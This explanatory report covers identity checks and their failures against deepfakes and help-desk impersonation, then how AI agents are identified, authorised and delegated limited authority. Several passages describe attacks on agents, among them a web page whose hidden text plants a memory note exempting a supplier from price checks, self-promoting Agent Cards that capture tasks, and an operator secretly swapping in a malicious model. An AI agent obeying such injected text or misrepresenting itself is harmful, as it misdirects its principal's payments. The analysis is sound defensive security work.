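In all of these systems, somebody has to decide that the manager is who he says he is before giving him a key, usually by looking at his face, a photograph of his passport, or both. Somebody often decides whether to replace the key by listening to him on the telephone. Even vLEI issuers check a company's representatives with identity documents and a live meeting, which may take place by video. Critics can fairly say that cryptographic trust has moved recognition to the start of the chain instead of removing it. A thief who gets through that first check holds a real key in someone else's name and passes every later check.

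Hong Kong police reported that fraudsters used eight lost identity cards to apply for 90 loans and register 54 bank accounts between July and September 2023. On at least 20 occasions, they used deepfakes to get past face-recognition software that compared the applicant with the picture on the card. A video call with a human checker may be no safer. In 2022 a researcher from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, defeated six video-identification services by combining images of different identity documents with free software and red watercolour paint.

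Employers enrol people too, when they give a new recruit a laptop and an account. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get remote jobs in the United States. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman kept the employers' laptops at her home so that the workers seemed to be logging in from inside the country. If those employers had issued a security key to every recruit, the keys would have gone to her home with the laptops.

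In 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to resist fraud, hired a software engineer who was using someone else's identity, even though it had interviewed him by video four times. KnowBe4 confirmed that he matched the photograph on his application, but the photograph was a stock picture that someone had altered with AI. He also passed a background check, because the identity belonged to a real American. KnowBe4 discovered the deception only when his laptop began loading malicious software, and said that it lost no data.

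Attackers who exploit account recovery often target the help desk. Clorox, a maker of cleaning products, is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, over an attack in August 2023. It alleges that a caller posing as an employee asked for a new password, and that a help-desk worker supplied one and reset the employee's second login factor without checking the caller's identity. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million. Cognizant denies responsibility and says Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk services. The chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer said that an attack on the company in April 2025 also began with an impersonation. The company expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million.

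These sums are the cost of whole intrusions, of which the impersonation was only the first step, so they do not measure what a better identity check would have saved. The Clorox complaint describes no voice clone, and if it is accurate, the caller only had to ask for a reset. Passkeys would not have stopped him, since a help-desk worker willing to reset a login factor for a stranger could also have registered the stranger's new key. AI imitation makes the problem worse mainly for organisations that do check callers, by listening to their voices or asking them to turn on their cameras.

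### What better checks cost

Moving recognition to the start helps because enrolment and recovery are rare. A manager who approves ten payments a week makes 2,600 approvals in five years. If the clerk relies on his voice, each approval is a chance for an impostor. If she relies on his key, the firm might have to identify him only three times, once at enrolment and once after each of two lost phones. It can spend an hour on each of those checks, which it could never do for every payment. But one mistake now lets an impostor approve every later payment until somebody notices, so the change is an improvement only if the firm actually spends the hour.

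**Reading the document's chip.** The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (2026) sets rules for people who enrol in a wallet remotely by combining an existing medium-assurance electronic identity with a further check. If that check uses an identity document, the service must read the reference photograph from the document's chip by radio, not from a picture of the page, and must authenticate the chip using either passive or active authentication. Passive authentication verifies the issuing state's signature on the data, which exposes an altered photograph but not a complete copy of the signed data. In active authentication, the chip signs a fresh number with a private key that it does not release, so a copy fails.

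Watercolour and retouched photographs no longer work against this check. But the service must still compare the photograph with the applicant's face, and an attacker with a stolen passport can feed a face swap into that comparison, as in the attacks Firc and colleagues staged. The European Commission's rules bar anyone from upgrading an electronic identity first issued on the basis of an automated face comparison, apparently because the same false face might pass twice. Applicants also need a document with a chip and a phone that can read it, so people without documents cannot use this route.

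**Meeting in person.** Face-swapping software can't disguise someone who appears in person. If the 309 employers in the Chapman case had required recruits to collect their laptops in person with an identity document, the scheme would have needed people willing to appear as each of the 68 stolen identities. Accomplices could still do so with good forgeries, but they would risk arrest each time. The requirement burdens honest recruits and customers who live far from an office, and companies that hire remotely because they have no office nearby. An employer can instead pay a notary or a post office to check identities, but then relies on the notary or clerk to be careful.

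**Asking several people to vouch.** A firm could require colleagues to confirm that the manager has lost his phone before it accepts a new key. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of fooling any one of three colleagues, and an honest manager has a 90% chance of reaching each. The firm then has to choose how many must agree:

| Rule | Thief succeeds | Honest manager succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One named colleague | 10% | 90% |
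| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 72.9% |

Requiring two of three is better than one on both counts. But the figures hold only if the colleagues' mistakes are independent. If all three join the same video call and hear the same cloned voice, a clone that fools one may well fool the others, and the thief's chance stays near 10%. Each colleague should contact the manager separately, through a number or address already on file. This takes three people's time, and a new employee may not know three people well enough.

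Before a new key works, a bank can hold the recovery request for three days, send a warning to every device and address it has on file, and let the owner cancel the request. An impostor can't shorten the wait by imitating the owner's voice. Apple uses a shorter delay on iPhones with its theft protection turned on. Away from familiar places, the owner must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour, and pass it again before changing the account password.

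A delay protects only owners who see the warning, so a thief may choose a time when the owner is on a long flight or in hospital. It also makes every honest person who has lost a phone wait. In a company where 50 employees a month lock themselves out, a three-day wait would mean they lose 150 days of access a month, and managers would soon press the help desk to make exceptions. A firm can reduce the disruption by letting the new key open email and calendars at once while it withholds payments and changes to other people's accounts until the wait is over. It would then have to ensure that nobody could use email to reset anything else.

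## Identifying an AI agent

Before anyone can tie a key to an AI agent, they have to decide what the key should identify. An employee who registers a key has one body and, usually, one passport, but an AI agent has neither. A firm's purchasing agent may run as forty copies at noon and none by evening, while other firms run the same software for their own purposes.

### Five things an identifier can name

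Suppose the manager tells his purchasing agent to buy 200 chairs, and the agent starts a sub-agent to collect quotes. A supplier who receives the sub-agent's request might want to identify the model (the trained network that produces the text), the software (the program around the model, with its instructions and tools), the running copy, the operator (the company that runs the software) or the principal. In the arrangement below, the two agents share only the principal.

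| | Purchasing agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A large model from one AI company | A cheaper model from another |
| Software | A purchasing product | A price-comparison tool |
| Running copy | Started at 9:00, still running | Started at 11:02, gone by 11:04 |
| Operator | The purchasing product's maker | A price-comparison company |
| Principal | The manager's firm | The manager's firm |

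*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the trained model, the configured agent, the running program and the authority that a principal has delegated. It warns that confusing these leads to solutions that do not fit the problem. For example, the model does little to identify an agent, because two companies can use the same model even if one company's agent buys chairs and the other's answers medical questions.

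What the supplier wants to do determines which of the five it needs. If the sub-agent orders 2,000 chairs instead of 200, the supplier needs the name of someone it can bill or sue. An agent has no legal personality, so that someone has to be the operator or the principal. The running copy matters mainly as evidence, because its log may show where the extra zero came from.

To decide whether the sub-agent may see trade prices, the supplier needs to know what the principal is entitled to and has authorised. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that knowing which software is making a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. A service can also sometimes check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The supplier may need proof only that some registered trade customer sent the agent.

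Abusive AI agents are hard to block. If one copy of an agent sends a supplier 10,000 requests a minute, the narrowest remedy is to block that copy, but the operator can start another within seconds. Blocking the operator lasts longer but also shuts out its honest customers. Blocking everyone who uses the same model would punish unrelated companies, and the supplier usually can't tell which model an agent uses.

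Standards bodies have not agreed on how to identify an AI agent. Flanagan describes a joint session at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, where participants discussed how OAuth's identifiers for apps had blurred the difference between a piece of software and a running copy of it. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie identities to hardware, software or organisational boundaries. The chair order suggests using more than one identifier: a lasting one for the operator, whom the supplier may have to sue next year, and a temporary one for a sub-agent that exists for two minutes.

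### Agents as workloads

Companies already have to identify the programs that call one another inside their data centres. Engineers call each running program a workload, and many identify workloads with an open standard called SPIFFE, which Uber, Stripe and Netflix use in production. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose treating an AI agent as another workload, one that repeatedly consults a language model and calls tools. The writers work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. They call the full set of functions an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, and it identifies an agent in four steps:

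1. **Attestation.** When a copy of the agent starts, a provisioning service gathers evidence about what software is running and where, such as the cloud account, the machine and whether the program is the approved version. It checks this against the operator's policy. For riskier work, the policy may demand several independent pieces of evidence, including some from secure hardware.
2. **Identifier.** If the evidence passes, the service assigns an identifier that combines the name of the organisation's trust domain with a path, such as "purchasing/agent".
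3. **Short-lived certificate.** The service signs a certificate that ties the identifier to a public key and expires soon, perhaps within an hour. Software renews it automatically and can repeat the attestation each time.
4. **Authenticated call.** When the agent calls another service, both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. This is called mutual TLS. On an ordinary secure web page, only the site does so.

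Attestation is how an agent is enrolled, and it has to be automatic. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of large organisations that found 144 non-human identities for every human one. If staff spent an hour checking each, as a careful firm might when enrolling a manager, the checks would take 18 eight-hour days per employee.

Short lifetimes limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. A thief who copies a key at a random moment has on average 30 minutes to use it if the key is valid for an hour, and six months if it is valid for a year. Many agents still use API keys, which are fixed strings that often never expire. Kasselman and colleagues call them unsuitable because they are bearer tokens and do not convey identity. But according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their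 own right.

Large services often place a proxy in front of their systems, which causes a problem for mutual TLS. The proxy ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one behind it, so the program that handles the order never receives the agent's certificate. The draft therefore also lets the agent sign each request. The signature can cover the type of request, its target and a digest of its content, so it can still be checked after the request passes through a proxy. The receiving program must then guard against replayed requests.

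Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to any of the agent's credentials. The program around the model keeps the private key and signs on the model's behalf. This protects the key against prompt injection, in which an attacker gets an agent to follow instructions placed in text it reads. A model that never had the key can't be tricked into revealing it, but an attacker may still trick the model into requesting a bad order, which the program would then sign.

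Researchers disagree about how well this design suits sub-agents. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, argues that SPIFFE needs too much dedicated infrastructure and issues certificates too slowly for agents that exist only briefly, though he accepts that for stable programs in a cluster it gives stronger guarantees than his own protocol. Otsuka and colleagues consider it the most mature option, able to serve thousands of copies at once. Both may be right, since a company that already runs SPIFFE can easily add agents to it, but a small firm would have to build the system first.

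A supplier outside the firm's trust domain also needs a reason to accept the firm's certificates. If an operator gives every copy of a service the same identifier, the supplier can tell from its records which service called but not which copy.

The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted the proposal, but it is not yet a finished standard. A working-group version replaced Kasselman and colleagues' draft in September 2026. Prakash and Otsuka's team both criticised an earlier version for leaving its security sections unfinished. The July version has a security section, but it mostly refers readers to the security advice in the standards it combines.

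NIST also favours building on existing standards. Drawing on public comments about the agency's February questions, NIST staff wrote in a series of posts that many of the problems with agent identity have troubled identity management for decades. The second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), moved from current practice to design principles.

### Signed web requests

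A supplier's public website receives visits from agents whose operators have no prior arrangement with it. Websites have usually identified automated visitors by the name in each request, which anyone can copy, or by internet address, which may change or belong to several programs at once. Web Bot Auth, an IETF project, adds a signature. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing chosen parts of a web request, as follows:

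1. The operator publishes its public keys in a directory on its own domain.
2. The agent adds the directory's location to its request. It then signs at least the name of the site it is calling, together with the times between which the signature is valid and an identifier for the key.
3. The site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature and the times.
4. The site applies its own rules for that operator, such as admitting it, limiting how often it may call, or refusing it.

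A signature protects only the parts of a request that the agent signs. If the agent signs only the site's name, someone could change a request to read a price list into a request to place an order, and the signature would still pass. Encryption prevents outsiders from making that change in transit, but it doesn't stop a dishonest proxy that handles the decrypted request. Kasselman and colleagues warn of a similar problem when an agent signs a request's path but not the domain or the type of request.

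Web Bot Auth identifies an agent's operator but not its principal. The operator of a travel assistant may sign all its customers' requests with one key, so a site that wants to block a single abusive customer has to ask the operator for help or block everyone. The signature lets a site recognize the same operator across visits, but anyone can register a domain and publish a key, so the site, or an infrastructure firm acting for it, still has to decide whether the operator is honest.

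A dishonest agent can leave its requests unsigned and pose as a person using a browser. The scheme helps a site admit agents it wants, but it exposes unwanted ones only if the site also refuses or restricts unsigned visitors, many of whom are people.

### Agent cards and self-managed identifiers

Agents also have to find and assess each other. In Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, its skills and how to reach it. The operator can sign the card, but Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. Prakash notes that the cards are self-declared and not backed by any attestation.

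A false card can do harm even when the agent's identity is genuine. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave SpiderLabs, which found that a malicious agent could use its card to attract most of the available tasks without failing any identity check. For example, a price-comparison agent might describe itself as the best choice for every kind of purchase. If the manager's agent chooses helpers by reading their cards, it would send that agent all its work.

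Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) adds two kinds of identifiers that a recipient can check, one for long-lived agents and one for short-lived agents. An "aip:web" identifier contains a domain name and a path, which the recipient uses to fetch a signed document containing the agent's public keys. This suits a purchasing agent that runs for months. An "aip:key" identifier is the public key itself, so the recipient has nothing to fetch. The purchasing agent can create one for its two-minute sub-agent without contacting anyone. A bare key does not show who is behind the sub-agent, so the sub-agent must also carry a delegation token signed by the agent that started it.

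Prakash says the signature on the "aip:web" document reveals tampering even if an attacker takes over the domain, but this is true only for recipients who already know the agent's key. The agent signs the document with its own key. An attacker who controls the domain could therefore publish a new document with a new key and a matching signature, and a supplier dealing with the agent for the first time would have no reason to doubt it.

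AIP verifies a simple token in 0.049 milliseconds using the programming language Rust, and in 0.189 milliseconds using Python. In a system of several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of a total of about 2.7 seconds. Agents spend nearly all their time waiting for the model, so the delay is a poor reason to skip the check. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers for MCP, a protocol through which agents call tools, which found that none of them required authentication. MCP now supports OAuth but leaves it optional.

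AgentDID relies on decentralised identifiers, or DIDs, which their owners create from a key pair without asking a registrar. In Xu and colleagues' design, a controller creates the agent's keys and records its DID on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. An issuer then signs credentials that state, for example, what the agent can do. When another agent sends a challenge, the first agent signs it together with its credentials. It must also supply evidence of its current condition, such as its workload and whether its context is still valid. This evidence is meant to catch an agent whose credentials are genuine but out of date.

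Xu and colleagues measured delays of seconds and transaction fees below one US dollar on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain. These are acceptable for an agent that will run for a year but less suitable for sub-agents. If each registration cost 50 cents, a firm that started 1,000 sub-agents a day would pay $500 a day, and a delay of several seconds is noticeable when a sub-agent runs for two minutes.

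Researchers disagree about whether agents need decentralised identifiers (DIDs). In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) argue that a central registrar is poorly suited to software that can be copied and retired at machine speed, across platforms that do not trust one another. Prakash replies that anyone relying on a DID still needs an outside reason to trust it. That reason usually comes from an issuer, so the central authority that DIDs were meant to avoid tends to return in another form.

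Blocking an identifier also does little to stop abuse when identifiers are free. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid DIDs at negligible cost, so a supplier that blocks one may soon face many new ones. The supplier could instead accept only DIDs with a credential from a known operator, and block the operator if its agents abuse the service.

### Identifiers with information attached

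*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making relevant information available to those who deal with it. A user may want to know whether the system has a safety certificate, an investigator may want to know whom to question after an accident, and someone watching it malfunction may want to know whom to call to shut it down.

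They compare AI systems to aircraft. A particular Boeing 747 has its own identity and history, but investigators can also use what they know about other 747s. Similarly, an ID for the manager's sub-agent could lead to a record of that one copy, the incident history of its software and model, and the operator's emergency contact. This would cover several of the five things in one place. They think IDs are most justified for systems that could have a large effect, such as those that make financial transactions or contact people.

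The company that deploys a system would be in the best position to create its IDs, since it starts the sessions and knows their settings, but it would also have the most to lose from recording an accident. An outside issuer could sign facts such as a safety certificate, but the supplier would still depend on the deploying company to report most of what happened during the session. If many services can read the same ID, they may be able to connect one person's activities across all of them, a danger Flanagan also raises.

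### When the agent changes but its certificate does not

Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". An hour in the life of the purchasing agent shows how much can change inside the container:

- At 9:00 the agent passes attestation and receives a certificate valid until 10:00.
- At 9:20 the AI company that supplies the model replaces it with a new version under the same name.
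- At 9:30 an employee edits the agent's instructions, which the program loads from a database.
- At 9:40 the agent reads a web page with hidden text and saves a note in its memory that one supplier needs no price check.

At 9:50 the agent sends an order to that supplier. Its certificate is valid and its key has not changed, because the same program is running on the same machine. The attestation may not have covered the model, since many agents use a model that runs on another company's servers. Renewing the certificate at 10:00 will reveal only changes in what the provisioning service examines, and a service that examines only the program file would miss all three.

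Some of these changes could be deliberate. Ramil and colleagues describe an operator who registers a valid identifier, earns a good reputation and then secretly substitutes a malicious model. They propose tying the identifier to two fingerprints: a digest of the model and a record of how the agent normally behaves. A relying party can then compare the agent's current behavior with that record.

A digest is convincing only if something trustworthy computes it from the running model. Otherwise a dishonest operator can swap the model and keep reporting the old digest. Secure hardware could guard against this, but Ramil and colleagues leave it out so that their framework will work on more systems. They rely on the behavioural record to reveal a swap.

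An agent's behaviour can reveal that its model has been crudely replaced, but a careful replacement is harder to catch. If the new model misdirects one order in 1,000, a supplier that examines 100 orders has about a 10% chance of seeing a bad one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A more sensitive test would also flag many harmless changes, because honest operators update their models too. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input, which makes its normal behaviour hard to define.

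### Separate evidence of reliability

A supplier may know exactly which agent sent an order and still not know whether the agent gets quantities right. Similarly, a passport identifies a person but does not show whether they can do a job, so employers use references and examinations. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equivalent for agents. Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. The proposal is a working draft, developed largely at MLCommons, an organisation known for AI benchmarks.

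An Agent Reliability Profile applies to one deployment of an agent, because the same product is much riskier when it can make payments than when it can only read. The profile records the model and its version, the surrounding software, the tools, the credentials, the hosting and the accountable owner. It also includes a testable claim that the agent works reliably within a stated setting, degree of autonomy, range of actions and set of controls.

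Autonomy has five tiers. At the lowest, T0, the agent can only read or suggest. At T2, it carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every important action. At T4, it acts without real-time approval, and software blocks anything outside its limits. The purchasing agent might have a T2 profile for orders up to $4,000 from approved suppliers. If the firm then let it order without the manager's approval, the profile would no longer apply.

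The evidence behind a profile has three levels of strength. An Asserted Profile is based on documents from the institution that runs the agent. For a Validated Profile, the institution also tests the agent in its own environment, and for a Verified Profile, a qualified outsider runs those tests. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no profile, however good its average performance. This matters for purchasing because an agent that handles 999 orders correctly and sends the thousandth to a thief still has an excellent average.

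Profiles also expire, and a new model, an extra tool, wider credentials or weaker controls can void one early or narrow what it covers. Profiles therefore deal more directly than the identity schemes do with an agent that changes while its certificate stays valid, but somebody still has to notice the change. If an employee edits the agent's instructions, the firm can see the edit, but the supplier can check only that the profile carries a valid signature and has not expired. The supplier therefore depends on the firm to withdraw a profile that is no longer accurate, or on an independent assessor to keep monitoring the agent after the test.

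Testing every agent separately would also be expensive. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. They suggest giving such a platform a baseline profile that sets limits no agent built there can exceed, such as a maximum autonomy tier and a fixed list of available tools. Each agent's profile could then refer to the baseline instead of repeating the proof of those limits. If any agent exceeded the limits, the baseline would fail, along with every profile that depended on it.

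## Passing authority from a person to an agent

An agent has only the authority its principal gives it, even if it passes every identity check and reliability test. A finance director who wants her purchasing agent to place orders can either let it log in as her or give it a credential that names them both.

### Impersonation and delegation

Letting the agent log in as her is quicker. She gives it her password, or lets it work in a browser where she has already signed in, and the supplier's system treats everything the agent does as hers. This is called impersonation. As with the password sharing that OAuth replaced, the agent can do whatever she can, including closing the account.

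In delegation, the agent presents a token that identifies the director as the source of the authority and the agent as the one using it. The supplier can then give the agent fewer permissions than the director, record their actions separately, and revoke the agent's access without affecting hers.

South and colleagues illustrate the danger of impersonation with a doctor whose AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials that do not mention its limitations. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and opens every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes. It adds a standard warning that it did not use all the available information, which the doctor overlooks. If the credentials had stated that the agent could read only text, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review.

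Some companies make the opposite mistake and give an agent more power than any single user has. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) describes how customer-service bots have traditionally used one service account with access to every customer's data. The bot identifies the caller and puts that customer's identifier in each request. A language model may put in the wrong identifier and order a prescription for a different patient, and the pharmacy's system will accept the order because the account can act for all of them. If the bot's token were valid only for the patient on the line, the wrong identifier would produce an error message.

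### Three tokens

South and colleagues build their design on OpenID Connect, which adds login to OAuth and is the standard behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. The director logs in at her identity provider. She registers the agent there, or the agent's vendor registers it automatically. She then signs a delegation token. The agent presents three tokens to a supplier, which can verify them through the identity provider.

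| Token | What it contains |
|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the director from her identity provider, as in an everyday login |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its documentation, abilities, known limitations and links to other systems |
| Delegation token | The director's signature, references to the other two tokens, the scope, and an expiry time or an address for checking revocation. It can also include a summary of the goal and an address for logging what the agent does |

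The references can be digests of the other two tokens. If a different agent copies the delegation token and presents it with its own Agent-ID token, the digest of that Agent-ID token does not match the one in the delegation token, and the supplier refuses.

A delegation token that the director signs herself is strong evidence of what she allowed, but an ordinary login does not give her a signing key. Her firm could supply one in a digital wallet. The firm could also let the identity provider sign after she presses a button, but the supplier would then rely on the provider to report her approval correctly.

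The design also requires a separate sign-in for each service the agent will use, which South and colleagues compare to setting up a new email client. The agent could skip these sign-ins and present the delegation token directly, but the service would have less assurance that the token is still current. W3C credentials would avoid the repeated sign-ins, though services would need new software to handle renewal and revocation at scale.

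### Turning plain language into rules

The director probably thinks of her instructions as sentences, but a supplier or a file system needs rules that ordinary software can apply. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as "this directory is read-only". They recommend enforcing limits on resources, because a computer can list its folders and databases but not every step that might count as drafting a report. A rule that blocks access to a folder also still holds if someone tricks the agent into trying to open it.

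They propose using a language model to write the rules and a person to check them:

1. The user writes that the agent may read and change the directories about "projectAlpha", but not the financial folders.
2. The model turns this into a formal policy that lists the projectAlpha directories and denies access to "financials2023".
3. The user corrects the policy if necessary and approves it. Ordinary access-control software then enforces it.

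The model could still miss a folder called "Q3 figures" that also contains financial data, and the user might not notice. If someone creates a "financials2024" folder inside a projectAlpha directory next month, the agent may have access to it unless somebody updates the policy. Long policies are also hard to check. An attacker could use prompt injection against the model that writes them, and South and colleagues suggest separating permission-setting from ordinary chat to reduce that risk. They leave it to future work to measure how accurate these translations are, so it is unclear how often users would have to catch an error.

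A policy can also require the agent to ask the user about anything the policy neither allows nor forbids. This saves the user from foreseeing every case, but people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

### How OAuth names the user and the agent

OAuth can already carry both names in what engineers call an on-behalf-of token. Suppose the purchasing agent has placed an order and now needs to call the firm's payment service. Under a standard called token exchange, it sends the authorisation server two tokens, one representing the director and one representing itself. The server checks whether this agent may act for her and returns a new token for the payment service:

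| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | Finance director | Whose authority the agent is using |
| act | Purchasing agent | Who is using it |
| aud | Payment service | Which service should accept the token |
| scope | Create payments | What the agent may do |
| exp | Friday, 17:00 | When the token expires |

The server can also issue a token with no "act" claim. That token identifies only the director to the payment service, which is impersonation again. A firm can therefore adopt token exchange without adopting delegation.

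If the agent passes the task to a sub-agent, a further exchange can put the sub-agent in "act" and nest the purchasing agent inside it. The standard allows this nesting, but a server may leave the earlier names out. Prakash's objection that token exchange keeps no record of the original chain is therefore too strong. His more serious objection is that only the authorisation server can narrow an OAuth token, so an agent that wants to give a sub-agent less authority has to ask the server for a new one.

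A scope such as "create payments" also doesn't limit the amount. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request more specific permission, such as to pay a named supplier up to €5,000. The software and the server must first agree on how to write those details. That is manageable for one company's service, but an agent may deal with hundreds of services that it first encounters during a task.

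*AI Agent Authorization* (2026), a draft for the IETF, combines existing OAuth extensions and adds no new mechanism. The IETF's OAuth working group is considering larger changes. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group held a series of meetings, starting in September 2026, on whether some of OAuth's old assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. She warns that the proposals differ in maturity and that discussing one does not make it a standard.

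### Two proposals called AAuth

Two unrelated proposals have the name AAuth. The more ambitious comes from Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard and now argues that agents need a new protocol. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, gives each agent its own key and an identifier that any service can verify, so that it can call a supplier it has never registered with. The director chooses a "person server" to represent her. When a supplier wants proof that she agreed to a request, the process works as follows:

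1. The agent gets a token from the person server that tells this supplier which person it acts for.
2. The supplier returns a signed statement of the access that the request needs.
3. The agent sends the statement to the person server, which consults the director if necessary.
4. The person server issues a token for that access, tied to the agent's key, and the agent uses it to call the supplier.

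In ordinary OAuth, the supplier checks tokens but does not sign anything. Here the supplier signs the statement in step 2, which stops an attacker from getting the director to approve access to one service and then using that approval at another.

Hardt's protocol also differs from on-behalf-of tokens in what the supplier learns, because the token from step 4 identifies the person but not the agent. Hardt reasons that a supplier has no relationship with the agents further up a chain and cannot judge them, and that these agents are the person's own tools and none of the supplier's business. The person server keeps the full record instead. This protects the director's privacy, but a supplier investigating a bad order would need information from the person server to find out which agents handled it.

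The protocol is still changing quickly. In April 2026 Hardt's draft had three kinds of token, and by version 11 in September it had five. It remains an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted.

Rosenberg and White's AAuth extends OAuth to a narrower case, in which someone phones or texts a company's AI agent and can't click through a login page during the conversation. The agent instead asks for personal details, such as a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a social security number, and sends them to the authorisation server. If they match a customer, the server issues a token that works only for that customer. For riskier actions, a human employee must approve a more powerful token.

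The main aim is to stop a language model from acting for the wrong customer by mistake. Suppose a pharmacy has 100 patients called John Smith, and the model gets one man's date of birth wrong. It reaches another patient only if one of the other 99 was born on that wrong date and has the same last four digits. If the roughly 36,500 possible dates and 10,000 possible endings are evenly spread, the chance is about 1 in 3.7 million.

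The details protect much less against impostors, because a thief who has bought John Smith's details can recite them. They work like a code word that the patient can't change and has already told many other companies. The draft also did not fully specify the new grant, and Rosenberg and White had not revised it when it expired in April 2026.

### Why authority may only narrow

The director's agent may hire a sub-agent to buy chairs, and that sub-agent may hire another to compare prices. Attenuation, the rule that authority passed on may be narrowed but never widened, keeps all of them within what she allowed. If Sᵢ is the scope at link i, meaning the set of everything the holder may do, and tᵢ is its expiry time, then for every link:

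**Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ and tᵢ₊₁ ≤ tᵢ**

Each link's scope is a subset of its parent's, and no link outlasts its parent. For example, if the director allows orders up to €5,000 until Friday, the agent can authorize a sub-agent to place orders up to €3,000 until Thursday. It can't authorize orders up to €6,000, or any order on Saturday. Because the rule holds at every link, the last sub-agent's authority fits within the director's grant, however long the chain.

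Hardt does not require this for calls from one service to another. In his example, a flight-booking service asks a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the traveller nor her agent could do directly. A strict subset rule would block the charge, so his protocol has the person server judge each call separately. But the booking service charges the card under its own arrangement with the processor, so the subset rule could still apply to the authority the traveller passed on, such as which flight to buy and at what price.

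Hardt is stricter about sub-agents. A sub-agent can't have sub-agents of its own, and its parent has to obtain every token for it, so the parent can refuse or narrow each request.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Macaroons, a kind of token that researchers described in 2014, let a holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. They rely on a keyed hash, which combines a secret with some text to produce a short tag. Here is how the purchasing agent could use one:

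1. The payment service combines its secret key with the token's identifier to make the first tag.
2. To add "expires Friday", it uses the first tag as the key for hashing those words, and gives the agent the resulting second tag without the first.
3. The agent adds "orders up to €3,000" in the same way and gives the sub-agent only the third tag.
4. When the sub-agent presents the token, the payment service starts from its secret key, recalculates every tag in order, and compares the last one.

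To remove the €3,000 limit, the sub-agent would need the second tag, which it can't work out from the third. It can add more restrictions because that requires only the third tag, which it has.

As Prakash points out, anyone who checks a macaroon needs the issuer's secret and could use it to forge tokens. This is acceptable when the payment service checks its own tokens, but a firm would not want to share its secret with every supplier.

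Prakash's own protocol, AIP, avoids this by using public-key signatures in a chain of blocks. The director's system signs the first block, containing the original scope and expiry. The purchasing agent adds and signs a block for its sub-agent. A supplier checks every signature and tests the order against the restrictions in all the blocks, so a sub-agent gains nothing by writing itself a higher limit. The first block also sets how many times agents may delegate, with a default of three, and each later block must give a reason for the delegation. The agent doing the work can add a final block reporting the result and the cost, but the report is only that agent's account unless someone else countersigns it.

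The chains stay small and quick to check. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. A token with five delegations is under 2.5 kilobytes and takes 0.745 milliseconds to check in Rust and 0.447 in Python. Prakash took these measurements on a single computer and has not run the protocol in production.

AIP also blocked all 600 attacks in his security test, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each, and repeating an attack on software that follows fixed rules adds little evidence. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six, missing only excessive delegation and a missing reason, which break rules that AIP itself introduces. The rule about reasons is also easy to satisfy, since a supplier has to reject an empty reason but can accept "task". The most useful result is that the software rejected all 100 attempts to widen a scope, budget or expiry time.

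### How €20,000 becomes €30,000

Attenuation fails when several sub-agents share a limit. Suppose the finance director gives her purchasing agent €20,000 in total, with at most €5,000 per order, until Friday. The agent starts one sub-agent to buy chairs and another to buy desks. It gives each a total of €15,000, with the same limit per order and the same expiry, so together they could spend €30,000, which is €10,000 more than the director allowed.

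Each sub-agent's €15,000 grant is a proper subset of the agent's own €20,000 grant, because the limit is lower and the other terms are the same. But if each of the two sub-agents places three orders of €5,000, they spend €30,000 in total. The director is then €10,000 over budget, even though every signature is valid and every order is within its limits. The subset rule doesn't prevent this because it compares each grant with its parent separately, without adding the two grants together.

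AIP does not prevent this. Prakash defines its budgets as ceilings on each token, not running balances, and leaves tracking total spending to the system running the agents. Even one sub-agent could exceed €15,000 by showing the same token to several suppliers, since no supplier can see what it ordered from the others. The €5,000 limit per order is easier to enforce because a supplier can check it by reading the order.

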